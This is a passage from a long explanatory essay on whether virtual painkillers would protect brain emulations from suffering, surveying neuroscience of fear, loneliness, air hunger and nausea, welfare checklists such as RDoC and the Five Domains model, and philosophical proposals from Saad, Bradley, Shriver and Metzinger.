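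| Painful heat | 0.66 | 0.60 | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| Unpleasant sounds | 0.31 | 0.38 | 34% | 29% | 5% |
| Unpleasant pictures | 0.49 | 0.64 | 21% | 32% | 25% |

Čeko and colleagues conclude that the common and specific patterns contribute about equally. But the percentages may say little about the brain. The team appears to have fitted both patterns to only four data points per person for each kind of experience, one for each level of intensity. With *k* predictors and *n* data points, random numbers explain on average

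k / (n − 1) = 2 / 3

of the variation, and each of the two predictors gets about half of the credit. The figures for pressure and sounds are close to that. The correlations are better evidence, because the researchers tested each pattern on people they had not used to train it. The patterns also predicted ratings in several other groups of people.

A common signal probably exists, but it is only part of what makes an experience unpleasant. The common pattern involved the amygdala, the anterior insula, the middle part of the cingulate and parts of the frontal lobes, while the specific patterns depended mostly on sensory regions. Reducing the common signal might make heat, noise and ugly pictures somewhat easier to bear. The study did not include grief, air hunger or nausea. It also measured unpleasantness by the wish to avoid something, which suits pain better than grief, since a bereaved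 woman may not want to avoid thinking about her husband.

Other scanning studies found differences between unpleasant states. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, found a brain pattern that predicted how bad people felt when they looked at unpleasant pictures. The pattern did not respond to physical pain, and no single brain system was necessary or sufficient for the prediction. Zhou, Wager and colleagues (2021) found that the pattern for consciously felt fear was spread widely across the brain and differed from the patterns for learned threat and for negative emotion in general. As with heat and rejection, these different patterns could still share some neurons.

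A region may also respond to several unpleasant events without making any of them unpleasant. Horing and Büchel (2022), in *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, taught 47 people to predict painful heat or loud sound from abstract pictures, then repeatedly changed which picture led to which. This let them compare two kinds of prediction error:

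signed error = intensity received − intensity expected

unsigned error = |intensity received − intensity expected|

Someone who expects mild heat of 25 on a 100-point scale and receives 75 has a signed error of +50. If they expect 75 and receive 25, the signed error is −50, and they are presumably relieved. The unsigned error is 50 in both cases. The front of the insula tracked the unsigned error for both heat and sound, while a region at the back tracked the signed error for heat but not for sound.

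The shared signal at the front of the insula seems to represent surprise, since it is equally strong whether things turn out better or worse than expected. Silencing it might slow learning without making the heat less unpleasant. The signal at the back does differ between better and worse outcomes, but silencing it would not make sounds less unpleasant. These results concern only prediction errors, so the insula may still carry some other signal of general unpleasantness.

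### Fear, grief, air hunger and nausea

Fear is the state that could most plausibly be relieved along with pain. Berthier's patients seemed to lose their reactions to both, and painful and visual threats activate the same alarm neurons in the brainstem. But mice still froze when those neurons were blocked, and Corder's mice were no less anxious without working pain neurons. Panic could be even harder to prevent, because isoproterenol made the twins anxious even though they had lost most of the basolateral amygdala, the region that Corder and colleagues studied.

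The best evidence on grief comes from treatments that were not designed for it. Cingulotomy helps some people with depression, and opioids reduce the cries of separated animals. Studies of whether bereaved people grieve less after a cingulotomy are hard to find. Painful heat and rejection produce largely separate patterns in the brain, so engineers have little reason to expect that a precise treatment for the unpleasantness of pain would also relieve grief.

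Air hunger activates the cingulate and the insula, and morphine relieved it in Banzett's healthy volunteers, so it might respond to changes in those regions. Many people with advanced cancer are breathless as well as in pain, so surgeons could ask patients to rate their breathlessness before and after a cingulotomy. These ratings would be the first direct evidence of whether the operation relieves air hunger.

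Nausea is the least promising of the four, because some of the drugs that ease other kinds of distress cause it. Buprenorphine often caused nausea in the Israeli trial, and Kauvar's volunteers had to fast before their infusions to make vomiting less likely. Software could apply a drug's effects to the cingulate without affecting the neurons that detect toxins, but this would only avoid causing nausea, not relieve nausea that an emulation already had. To relieve it, engineers would do better to change the parabrachial neurons, which receive signals about both motion and toxins, or to fix its cause.

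Engineers would therefore probably need several interventions to reduce the unpleasantness of all four states. A simulated opioid might ease pain, separation distress and air hunger, but it could leave panic unchanged and make nausea worse. A lesion as large as a cingulotomy's might affect more states than a change to a few selected cells, but engineers could not know which ones without asking the emulation about each.

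### What would the emulation lose?

An emulation that lost its caution would not necessarily be injured. Corder's mice stayed in heat and cold that could have harmed their paws, but software need not simulate burns or frostbite. An emulated person who ignored threats could still be harmed in other ways. If she reacted like Berthier's patients, she might shrug when a stranger threatened to copy her without permission, and not warn anyone. If she controlled a robot, her lack of caution could also endanger other people.

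Apathy would be harder to notice. One man's pain scores fell by 55% over two years of cingulate stimulation, but he also became more apathetic and had more trouble planning. An emulated woman with the same side effect might not complain if a programmer set her carbon dioxide too high. Her silence would do little harm if the dampening had removed her air hunger, but if it had removed only her initiative, she could still feel that she was suffocating and not ask for help.

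After dampening the unpleasantness of an emulated woman's states, engineers could ask her directly about each kind of distress instead of waiting for her to complain. They could also switch the dampening off for an hour and ask which condition she preferred. Some people with implanted stimulators asked doctors to turn the devices back on even though their pain had fallen only modestly, so a change that looks small on a rating scale may still be worth having. But if she were apathetic, she might accept whatever she was offered, so she should make her first decision before anyone turns the dampening on. She should also be able to set a date when it switches off unless she asks to continue.

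## What should a checklist for suffering in emulations contain?

A useful checklist would cover pain, fear, panic, loneliness, grief, air hunger, thirst, hunger, itch, nausea, disorientation, frustration and boredom, and give engineers signs to monitor for each. No existing framework does both. The best-known one in psychiatry leaves out most bodily states, while one from animal welfare science includes nearly all of them but has little about the brain. Monitoring is most reliable in an unaltered emulation, because changing a brain to relieve distress can also break the link between the distress and its usual signs.

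### Threat, loss and frustration

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) created the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) so that researchers could study functions such as fear or attention without starting from a psychiatric diagnosis. RDoC sorts these functions, known as constructs, into six domains. The domain most relevant to suffering is "negative valence systems", which covers responses to unpleasant situations.

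About 40 researchers drew up this domain at a workshop in Maryland in March 2011. They began with three draft constructs: fear, aggression and distress, according to NIMH's *Negative Valence Systems*. They found "distress" too vague to define and ended with five constructs, which are still listed in NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs*.

| Construct | Meaning | Main brain regions | Examples of measures |
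|---|---|---|---|
| Acute threat (fear) | Response to immediate danger | Amygdala, periaqueductal grey, hypothalamus, insula | Freezing, avoidance, startle, sweating, heart rate |
| Potential threat (anxiety) | Response to distant or uncertain danger | Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis | Cortisol, startle in bright light (rodents) or darkness (people) |
| Sustained threat | Unpleasant state after weeks or months of something worth escaping | Amygdala, cingulate, part of the thalamus, striatum | Attention to threats, helplessness, loss of interest in rewards |
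| Loss | Being deprived of an important companion, object or situation | Amygdala, insula, posterior cingulate, default network | Withdrawal, crying, rumination, poor sleep and appetite |
| Frustrative nonreward | Reaction to getting no reward despite repeated or sustained effort | Striatum, orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala, hypothalamus | Mainly aggression |

The researchers separated fear from anxiety by how close and certain the danger is. They were less sure about sustained threat, which might just be prolonged fear or anxiety. They provisionally made it a separate construct, partly because one nucleus in the thalamus seems to distinguish lasting threats from brief ones.

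Each construct has entries for genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. NIMH's *Acute Threat (“Fear”)* lists the stress hormone cortisol under molecules, the periaqueductal grey under circuits, heart rate under physiology, freezing under behaviour and a distress scale under self-report. It also lists experimental methods, such as fear conditioning.

### Why RDoC suits an emulation

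Researchers can record only a small share of a living mouse's neurons at once, and implanting the equipment may disturb the mouse. In an emulation, the activity of every neuron is already a number in the program. If an emulated mouse freezes, engineers can go back to that moment and check each circuit that RDoC associates with fear. They can also compare the activity in those circuits with the mouse's heart rate and behaviour, if they have given it a body.

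The other levels depend on how much detail the engineers copied. A model built from synapse counts has no cortisol to measure. Even in a more detailed emulation, cortisol would be a poor sign of suffering because, as the workshop participants noted, pleasant events can activate the stress-hormone system too.

### What RDoC leaves out

RDoC has no construct for pain, and pain appears only indirectly on NIMH's page about fear. The page lists the cold pressor test, in which a person holds a hand in ice water, as a method. It lists analgesia as a behaviour, because frightened animals can become less sensitive to pain. It also lists inhaling carbon dioxide as a way to study fear, although this can also cause air hunger.

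NIMH lists hunger and thirst in another domain, as drives that affect how alert an animal is, and describes this alertness as distinct from valence. It has no constructs for breathlessness, itch, nausea or boredom. It includes the sense that one's body is one's own among the sensorimotor systems, but does not treat the loss of that sense as a form of suffering.

The workshop participants never meant their list to be complete. They preferred a few constructs with well-understood circuits, and left out guilt, shame and disgust. That approach was sensible for a research programme but would be a bad way to write a checklist, because an emulation can suffer from a state whose circuit nobody has found.

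*Self-report indicators of negative valence constructs within the research domain criteria (RDoC)* reports that some of the fear scales RDoC lists actually measure anxiety, that none of the scales for frustrative nonreward clearly measures it, and that loss and sustained threat have no specific scales. NIMH's workshop group had deliberately set questionnaires aside for the last three constructs because the existing ones were too closely tied to psychiatric diagnoses, and it called for new ones. The lack of suitable questionnaires matters a great deal for an emulated woman, since her own account would be the best evidence of how she feels.

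A broader criticism is that RDoC reduces mental problems to brain circuits. *The NIMH Research Domain Criteria Initiative* discusses this objection, along with disputes about biomarkers and how broad a construct should be. RDoC's defenders can reply that behaviour and self-report have their own columns and circuits need not take priority over them. That is reasonable, but it leaves engineers without a rule for when the columns conflict. The man with an electrode in his periaqueductal grey, for example, had a stronger heart response to a threatening face but reported little fear.

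### A longer list from animal welfare

The Five Domains model covers more of the missing states. David Mellor and a colleague proposed it in 1994 to judge how experiments affect animals, and New Zealand has required its use in the ethical review of such experiments since 1997. An assessor examines an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and uses them to infer its mental state, the fifth domain.

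The first version of the Five Domains Model named only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear and pain, and used "distress" for everything else. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) replaced "distress" with two longer lists, neither of which includes itch. Breathlessness, thirst, hunger, pain, nausea, dizziness, weakness and sickness arise mainly from conditions inside the body, and each drives the animal to do something specific about it. Frustration, anger, helplessness, loneliness, boredom, depression, anxiety, fear, panic and hypervigilance depend mainly on the animal's surroundings.

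Mellor and colleagues grade harm from A (none) to E (very severe) by its intensity and duration. They reject numerical scores as falsely precise and accept that nobody can weigh one unpleasant state against another well enough to calculate an animal's overall quality of life.

Many users have calculated scores anyway. Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, found that researchers often asked panels to rate each domain without explaining how they had chosen the members or combined the ratings, and few checked whether another panel would agree. Hampton and colleagues conclude that the model is good for thinking of possible harms but not yet fit for measuring them. Engineers can likewise use it as a list of things to check.

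Jaak Panksepp's list is shorter and more closely tied to the brain. He proposed that mammals share seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and a panic or grief system that produces separation distress. He treated hunger, thirst and pain as bodily feelings outside these seven. *The Neuroscience of Sadness* traces sadness along a route similar to that of his separation distress circuit, from the periaqueductal grey to the lowest part of the anterior cingulate.

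Panksepp's list separates fear of a predator from distress at being alone, and engineers would need this distinction to choose which neurons to monitor. The list also includes pleasant activities that an emulation could be deprived of, such as play for a mouse kept alone or seeking for a mouse in an empty cage.

### The checklist

The table below combines these lists with the evidence on each state. The last column rates the evidence for the answer in the column before it.

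| State | Usual trigger | Route to the brain | What engineers could monitor | Would input removal stop it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain from injury | Damage or threatened damage | Nociceptors and dorsal horn | Dorsal horn output, pain neurons in the amygdala | Yes, in most cases | Strong |
| Pain without a stimulus | Stroke, nerve injury, amputation | Can begin in damaged nerves, spinal cord or brain | Unprovoked activity in pain pathways, self-report | Not reliably | Moderate |
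| Fear | Looming shapes, predator smells, learned cues | Eyes, nose and ears to the midbrain, amygdala and insula | Alarm neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, places avoided | No | Strong |
| Panic | High carbon dioxide, some drugs, sometimes nothing obvious | Sensors in the body and brainstem | Periaqueductal grey, attempts to escape, self-report | No | Moderate |
| Loneliness | Lack of company or touch | Touch and other senses to the hypothalamus | Isolation neurons, interest in company | No | Strong in mice, moderate in people |
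| Grief and rejection | Death, separation, bad news | Memory and understanding | Self-report, withdrawal | No | Moderate |
| Air hunger | Rising carbon dioxide with too little lung movement | Chemoreceptors and lung stretch receptors | Blood gases compared with breathing | No | Strong, from small experiments |
| Thirst | Salty blood, dry mouth | Salt sensors at the front of the brain | Thirst neurons, blood salt | No | Strong |
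| Hunger | Low leptin or glucose, too little food in the gut | Hormones and gut signals to the hypothalamus | AgRP neurons, energy signals | No | Strong |
| Itch | Irritated skin, faulty itch circuit | Itch fibres and dorsal horn | GRPR neurons, scratching | Depends on the cells removed, and could worsen it | Strong in mice, mixed in people |
| Nausea | Conflicting motion signals, toxins | Inner ears, gut or blood to the brainstem | Vestibular CCK neurons, avoided flavours | Not in general | Strong |
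| Disorientation | Missing, constant or mistimed senses | Several senses and memory | Sensory errors, questions about place and body | No | Weak, mostly by analogy |
| Frustration | A blocked goal | Reward circuits | Repeated failed attempts, aggression | No | Weak |
| Boredom | Monotony, nothing to do | Unknown | Interest in new objects, self-report | Probably not | Weak |

Only pain from an injury gets a clear "yes" for input removal. Isolation neurons and AgRP neurons are among the best neural markers, because their activity seems to be unpleasant in itself. Activity in the periaqueductal grey or parabrachial nucleus is harder to interpret, because these regions respond to several kinds of threat and have other functions. Combining a neural marker with the animal's behaviour is safer than relying on the marker alone.

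### A mouse alone in a bare cage

Suppose engineers emulate a mouse without nociceptors, keep its blood gases, salt and hormones at healthy values, and leave it alone in a virtual cage. The cage is brightly lit and has a smooth floor, one kind of food and nothing else. The mouse can't feel pain from an injury, and it isn't hungry, thirsty or short of air.

RDoC still suggests four possible problems. Bright light is one of NIMH's standard ways to make rodents anxious. The mouse has lost its companions and shelter, and both count as loss. It may try to build a nest and fail for lack of material, which could be frustrating. If the anxiety lasts for weeks, it could become a sustained threat.

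The Five Domains model adds unvarying food, light and temperature, along with boredom, loneliness and helplessness. Mellor and colleagues caution that poor conditions show only a risk of suffering, and that an assessor also needs evidence from the animal. The engineers could start with the isolation neurons. If these are active, the mouse is probably lonely. Boredom has no comparable marker, so they would have to judge it from behaviour.

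The engineers could open a door to a second chamber containing one of the mouse's sisters, a dark shelter, some nesting material and an unfamiliar object. A mouse that stays in the shelter may have been anxious about the light, while one that huddles with its sister probably wanted company. Exploring the object is harder to interpret, because contented mice do it too. They could compare this mouse with a second copy, started from the same saved state but kept in a furnished cage. If the copy from the bare cage spends far longer with the object, boredom is a more plausible explanation.

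No laboratory could run this comparison with living mice, because no two of them share the same memories and neurons. But the comparison would require keeping one copy in conditions that the engineers suspect are bad. They should therefore keep the test short, or skip it and give the mouse a sister, a nest and something to explore. They can do this without knowing whether the mouse is bored or lonely.

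### What carries over to a fly

A fly has no amygdala, hypothalamus or cortex, so most of the markers in the table do not apply to it, though some of the behavioural ones may. Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster, hopped and occasionally froze. Flies that had been feeding left their food and did not return straight away, and stayed away longer after more shadows.

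The researchers could explain this with a leaky integrator, an internal quantity that rises with each shadow and then drains away. If *n* shadows pass in quick succession and each adds one unit, the quantity after *t* seconds is

x(t) = ne<sup>−t/τ</sup>

where τ sets how slowly it drains. If the fly returns to its food once x has fallen to a threshold θ, the wait is

t = τ ln(n/θ)

With invented values of 10 seconds for τ and 0.5 for θ, the fly would stay away for about 7 seconds after one shadow and 21 seconds after four. A simple reflex would end with the shadow, so the flies seem to have a lasting internal state.

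Gibson and colleagues looked for "emotion primitives", features that different emotions share. Threatened flies entered a state that grew with the threat, outlasted it, made them leave something they wanted and affected more than one kind of behaviour. But a few lines of code could implement a leaky integrator, a variable that builds up with input and then fades, and hardly anyone would think that the code was afraid. In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, Gibson said that "we cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings". The experiment shows what to monitor in an emulated fly but doesn't show that the fly suffers. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* offers a neural signal that could also be monitored, rhythmic activity in a group of peptide-releasing neurons that influences how threatened flies react to what they see.

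Isolation also changes how flies sleep and eat. In *Chronic social isolation signals starvation and reduces sleep in Drosophila*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept male flies either alone or in groups of 25. One or three days alone did not reduce their sleep, but five or seven days did, mainly in the daytime. After a week alone, they also ate more than flies from groups. In a separate test, flies kept in pairs slept about as much as flies kept in groups of 100, so one companion seemed to be enough to prevent the sleep loss.

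After a week alone, gene activity in the flies' heads had changed in ways that resembled the effects of starvation, although food was always available. A hormone that rises during starvation increased, and a peptide that signals fullness decreased. The resemblance was partial, since only 32 of the 214 genes that Li and colleagues picked out were already known to change after a day without food. Silencing a group of neurons called P2 neurons prevented both the sleep loss and the extra eating. Activating them made flies that had spent only a day alone behave as if they had been isolated for much longer.

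Lost sleep is a doubtful sign of loneliness in flies. Lone, Potdar and colleagues (2016), in *Social Experience Is Sufficient to Modulate Sleep Need of Drosophila*, found that male flies slept more in the daytime after at least three days with another male. Isolated flies might therefore sleep less than paired ones because company makes flies sleepy, not because isolation distresses them. *Social Isolation Causes Behavioural Abnormalities and Reduces Synaptic Proteins in the Brains* reports that isolated females did not lose sleep. The evidence on hunger also conflicts, since *A genetic screen for Drosophila social isolation mutants* cites work in which isolated flies weighed less but had a normal appetite.

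The remedies may also differ between flies and mice. Castillo, Gugala and colleagues let isolated flies see, smell or touch others behind a divider (*Environmental modulation of social isolation-induced sleep loss in Drosophila*, 2026). None of these signals, alone or combined, restored their sleep, and a cramped space made the sleep loss worse. Touch was the most important sense for isolated mice, but engineers could not assume simulated touch would help an emulated fly.

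Eon's virtual fly could not reproduce this response to isolation because it largely lacks hormones and hunger, but a more detailed emulation might. Its engineers could monitor the P2 neurons and give the fly a companion and more room. Even if the fly's sleep then recovered, that would not show that it had been lonely.

### Access, monitor, prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent for preventing digital suffering. Engineers would create an advanced digital mind only if they had good grounds for knowing what its experiences would be like. They would then monitor it for the signs that accompany suffering in people, and keep it out of states that have those signs.

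Saad and Bradley justify the first step by adapting an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. Imagine that a woman is looking at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. She therefore keeps saying that the apple looks red. Now suppose that the finished chip brain sees green. At some stage, replacing a small part of the brain must have changed the colour she experienced. The surgeons could switch that part back and forth between neurons and chips, and her experience would alternate between red and green without her noticing. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a healthy, rational person could miss such a change, so they conclude that the chip brain's experiences are probably like the woman's.

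A digital mind passes their test if a series of small, function-preserving changes could in principle connect it to a normally functioning person. A faithful human emulation should pass, while an AI built on other principles almost certainly would not. The conclusion applies only if the digital mind is conscious, so it does not resolve Mandelbaum's doubt about whether software can feel anything.

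The argument is less useful for an emulated mouse. Saad and Bradley start from humans and leave animals to later research. A mouse cannot say what colour it sees, and it is less obvious that it would notice a change in its experience. For now, monitoring an emulated mouse depends on signs that researchers have tested in living mice, such as the activity of isolation neurons.

### When a marker stops working

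These signs are least reliable in an emulation that engineers have altered to reduce its suffering. Saad and Bradley's strategy, in its basic form, forbids cutting out a "pain centre", because the result would no longer work like any normal human brain, but it allows shielding the emulation from painful stimuli. Removing nociceptive input can be much like shielding, since an ordinary person's nociceptors are quiet most of the time and a brain that receives nothing from them is in a fairly ordinary state. Affective dampening might relieve more kinds of suffering, but it makes suffering harder to detect because it changes the brain itself.

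Suppose that a lonely mouse's distress depends partly on its isolation neurons and partly on some other group of cells that nobody has identified:

D = 0.6M + 0.4B

D is the distress, M is the activity of the isolation neurons and B is the activity of the other cells. In an ordinary lonely mouse, M and B might both be 10, so D is 10 and the isolation neurons are an excellent marker. If engineers silence those neurons, M falls to zero and a monitor that tracks M detects no distress, but D is still 4. The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise with any marker that the engineers suppress directly.

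The opposite error is also possible. If engineers silenced only the connection from the isolation neurons to the lateral habenula, the neurons would stay active, and a monitor would indicate loneliness even if the mouse no longer felt bad.

Saad and Bradley consider relaxing their rule to allow changes that imitate known human conditions, such as pain asymbolia or the effects of morphine and ketamine. People in these conditions can describe what they feel, so engineers would have some idea of what the altered emulation was going through. Those descriptions are useful only to the extent that the change matches the human condition. Saad and Bradley hope, for instance, for a version of asymbolia without its odd side effects, but nobody has ever reported what that version feels like.

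For a mouse, the engineers could test the alteration itself by having the program apply it in one of two identical chambers and undo it in the other, then seeing which chamber the mouse prefers. They would also need to check that the altered mouse can still learn to prefer a place where it has found sugar. A mouse that had stopped learning or caring about anything would show no preference between the chambers, however much it was suffering.

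## Are proposals to give emulations painkillers too narrow?

Virtual painkillers are a reasonable protection against pain but a poor one against suffering in general. An emulated mouse without nociceptive input could still be frightened, lonely, thirsty or short of air. Partial protection is still worth having, unless it makes people so comfortable with experiments that they run many more of them. In many experiments, providing water, company and a working virtual body would prevent more suffering than altering the brain, and engineers already know more about how to provide these things.

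### Who the charge applies to

Removing pain signals reliably prevents only the pain of injuries, because most other kinds of suffering do not depend on nociceptors. Proposals to give emulations painkillers are therefore too narrow if people offer them as protection from suffering in general. Sandberg never said that pain was an animal's only source of suffering, so the complaint in Ars Technica is inaccurate.

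The best defence of painkillers is that pain is the harm experimenters can most easily foresee. An experimenter who plans to break an emulated mouse's leg knows when the pain will start and which neurons will carry the signal, but may not notice that a programming error has left the mouse short of air. Pain may also be the worst harm in many experiments, though people find air hunger more threatening than equally intense pain. Emulations may also suffer in ways that painkillers don't relieve, but that isn't a reason to withhold painkillers.

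Sandberg also wanted more than painkillers. He asked for emulations to have a good quality of life, warned about monotony, and told Ars Technica that damaged emulations and perpetual hibernation could be ethical problems. Gizmodo also raises the ethics of killing conscious software. In the talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015), he suggested that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for an emulation. That rule could forbid an experiment altogether. The criticism that such proposals are too narrow therefore applies to anyone who adopts only his painkiller proposal.

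### Livestock that mind pain less

The closest real debate is about farm animals. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, argued that factory farms should switch to animals genetically engineered not to mind pain. He would have preferred people to give up factory-farmed meat, but did not expect enough of them to do so. Meat consumption per American had risen from 190 pounds in 1975, when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, to 222 pounds in 2007. Shriver thought that if factory farms were going to continue, they should at least hold animals that suffered less.

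His evidence came from two kinds of mutant mice. Feng Wei and colleagues deleted AC1 and AC8, enzymes that help neurons in the anterior cingulate strengthen their connections after an injury. The mice still reacted normally to heat and pressure, but after the researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant, they licked it much less than normal mice did over the next few hours. Injecting the cingulate with a chemical that boosts the same signalling pathway brought the licking back. Another team deleted P311, a peptide that is especially common in the cingulate. Those mice also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but did not learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin.

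The first change seems to reduce lasting pain without affecting sudden pain. The second is harder to interpret, because a mouse that learned poorly would fail the same test. *Knock out meat* (2009) questions Shriver's more basic assumption that everything unpleasant about pain arises in the affective pathway. If some of the unpleasantness belongs to the sensation itself, the engineered animals would still suffer when farmers branded or castrated them. Some patients find their pain less bothersome after a cingulotomy, which supports Shriver's view, but many of them get only partial relief.

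Shriver also considered suffering other than pain. Dairy cows, for instance, show signs of distress when farmers take away their calves, about once a year. The cingulate also plays a part in social pain, anxiety and depression, so a genetic change there might ease these too. But he admitted that the change might affect only pain and leave fear, anxiety and depression intact. The mice in Corder's later experiment minded pain less but were no less anxious, which hints that relieving pain may not relieve anxiety.

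Shriver's argument depends on an industry that already exists. But nobody keeps emulated mice yet, so researchers can still decide not to make any. The argument works better if each emulated mouse would replace a living one in the same experiment. Researchers would then be choosing between a living mouse and an emulated one that can suffer in all the same ways except from injury.

### Could partial relief increase suffering?

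The Prindle Institute points out that animals altered in this way are still sentient. A sow still cannot turn around in her pen, even if she does not mind her damaged joints. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the related objections that factory farming is immoral whether or not it causes pain and that engineered animals could help the industry economically. It also mentions a survey in which vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed pain-free laboratory animals.

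Shriver himself worried that people might become more careless or cruel towards the animals. He accepted the philosopher Bernard Rollin's principle that genetic engineering should leave animals no worse off than their parent stock. By that standard, engineers who remove an emulation's pain have to consider how staff will then treat it, as well as how the change affects its brain.

The bioethicists Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel have extended Shriver's proposal to research animals. Laboratories in the European Union use about 12 million animals a year, and EU law requires researchers to minimise the animals' suffering and to show that the expected benefits justify the harm. Both requirements would be easier to meet if the animals minded pain less. Devolder and Eggel accept that the animals might still suffer in other ways, such as fear in a mouse that isn't used to being handled or thirst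 in one that doesn't have enough water.

Faunalytics' *Pain, Animal Research, And Genetic (Dis)Enhancement* describes the concern that using animals genetically altered to suffer less pain would make experiments trivially easy to justify. Devolder and Eggel think the chance to improve welfare now is worth that risk. They compare their proposal to methadone, which reduces the harm of drug addiction while efforts to prevent it continue. They also point out that pain already distorts experiments by changing an animal's physiology and behaviour, so an altered animal might sometimes give better results.

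Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how many more experiments people would run. Suppose each experiment causes P units of suffering through pain and Q units in other ways. If removing the pain raises the number of experiments from N to M, total suffering increases when

M × Q > N × (P + Q)

or, equivalently, when

M / N > 1 + P / Q

If pain accounts for 60% of the suffering, removing it increases total suffering only if the number of experiments grows to more than two and a half times the original number. A laboratory using living mice would need many more animals, cages and staff for that, while one using emulations could copy a file and rent more computers. Devolder and Eggel's case is therefore weaker for emulations, unless something limits the number of copies.

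An ethics committee could provide that limit by counting fear, thirst and isolation as harms. But emulated mice might not get a committee. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most, and suspects that the law might neglect emulated animals too. He suggests letting people sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep some of the damages. This would encourage outsiders to look for abuse, but he admits it would also give them a financial interest in finding it.

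### Emma's disabled pain centre

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a painkiller for a human emulation. In their thought experiment, set in 2080, a company creates an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across these brains, so at first she can hardly think. The company spends the equivalent of millions of years adjusting her by trial and error. It erases her memories and makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. It also puts her through betrayal, social exclusion and bereavement to test whether she keeps the goals it has given her.

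Bradley and Saad think that developing Emma from the start with a "disabled pain center" might make her less susceptible to suffering, but would probably impair her ability to function. They compare this to the difficulty of keeping a person out of one psychological state without changing the rest of their mind. The comparison is more convincing for dampening affect than for removing nociceptive input. People without Nav1.7 have normal intelligence, so Emma could probably think well without input from nociceptors, though she might damage any body she controlled. Cingulotomy, by contrast, can reduce attention and initiative. Emma would still experience the bereavement with either change.

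The company could also monitor Emma and keep her out of states that correspond to suffering in humans. But for much of her training her brain is in states outside the normal human range, so evidence from humans may not show whether she is suffering. Bradley and Saad add that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering even if the suffering continues, since stopping Emma from complaining could be good for sales.

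Emma might also undergo "alien harms", which humans can neither experience nor imagine. Bats presumably have sensory experiences unlike ours, and an unusual mind might have its own ways of suffering. Sandberg similarly suggested to Ars Technica that software might experience something even worse than suffering. No checklist based on humans and mice can rule out such harms. They are less of a worry for an exact copy of one healthy mouse in a normal virtual body, because its brain should stay close to states that living mice experience. Engineers who fear alien harms therefore have a reason to improve the mouse's conditions before trying an untested change to its brain.

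Bradley and Saad do not claim that Emma's treatment would be typical. A company that copied one healthy volunteer could avoid her long period of confusion, and a kinder company would not stage a bereavement. But suffering is only one of the ten wrongs they describe, which also include deception, confinement and exploitation, so even a painkiller that worked for every kind of suffering would not address most of them. They doubt that the company could make up for these wrongs by giving Emma pleasure later, and pleasure for one copy would do nothing for an earlier, deleted copy.

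### Metzinger's four conditions

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must have negative valence. Finally, the self-model must be "transparent", meaning that the system does not recognise it as a model. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) illustrates transparency by contrasting an ordinary dreamer, who does not realise that she is dreaming, with a lucid dreamer, who does.

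If Metzinger is right, engineers could prevent all suffering by reliably blocking any one of the four conditions. Removing nociceptive input blocks none of them, because the emulation is as conscious as before, has the same self-model and can still enter unpleasant states by other routes. Affective dampening targets negative valence, but it would have to work on every unpleasant state, and no known intervention does.

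Since nobody knows how to block these conditions reliably, *Artificial suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Further work would gradually refine the moratorium into more precise, evidence-based limits. A faithful emulation of a mouse would presumably fall under the moratorium.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as he formulated it. If the error is to attribute human-like suffering to a machine, the objection is weaker for emulations than for other AI systems, because an emulation copies the workings of a brain that can suffer. Chomanski objects to outright bans on more practical grounds. A ban would give up any benefits emulations might bring, and could leave the work to unscrupulous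 people on a black market. One benefit would be fewer experiments on living mice, but only if emulations replaced those experiments rather than adding to them.

Bradley and Saad also suggest a moratorium, but they think it may be unrealistic, so they offer milder policies as well. One is a tax based on how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests and how badly its owner would be treating it if it had them.

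tax = signs of moral interests × mistreatment

With invented scores of 0.8 for the signs and 10 for the mistreatment, the owner pays a tax of 8 units. If removing pain lowers the mistreatment score to 4, the owner still pays 3.2 units for the remaining fear, isolation and thirst. Taxing every copy would also discourage a laboratory from running many more experiments once the pain had gone. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the scores.

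### Could an emulation be conscious without suffering?

Agarwal and Edelman look for a way to keep the benefits of consciousness without the suffering. They would keep the self-model and negative valence, because they think an agent needs both to pursue its goals effectively. They also reject making the self-model less transparent, because an agent constantly aware of its own information processing would probably be slower.

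Agarwal and Edelman's preferred solution is to change what the system identifies with. Most people identify with their self-model, but some advanced meditators report identifying with awareness itself. Agarwal and Edelman think a machine that did this could still have unpleasant states but would not suffer from them, because it would no longer experience itself as their subject. Metzinger links this bare awareness to the brainstem system that keeps the brain awake. Engineers might strengthen a similar signal in a machine and train the machine to pay attention to it. This might work to some extent in a human emulation, especially one scanned from an experienced meditator, but not in a mouse emulation, because engineers could not teach it to meditate.

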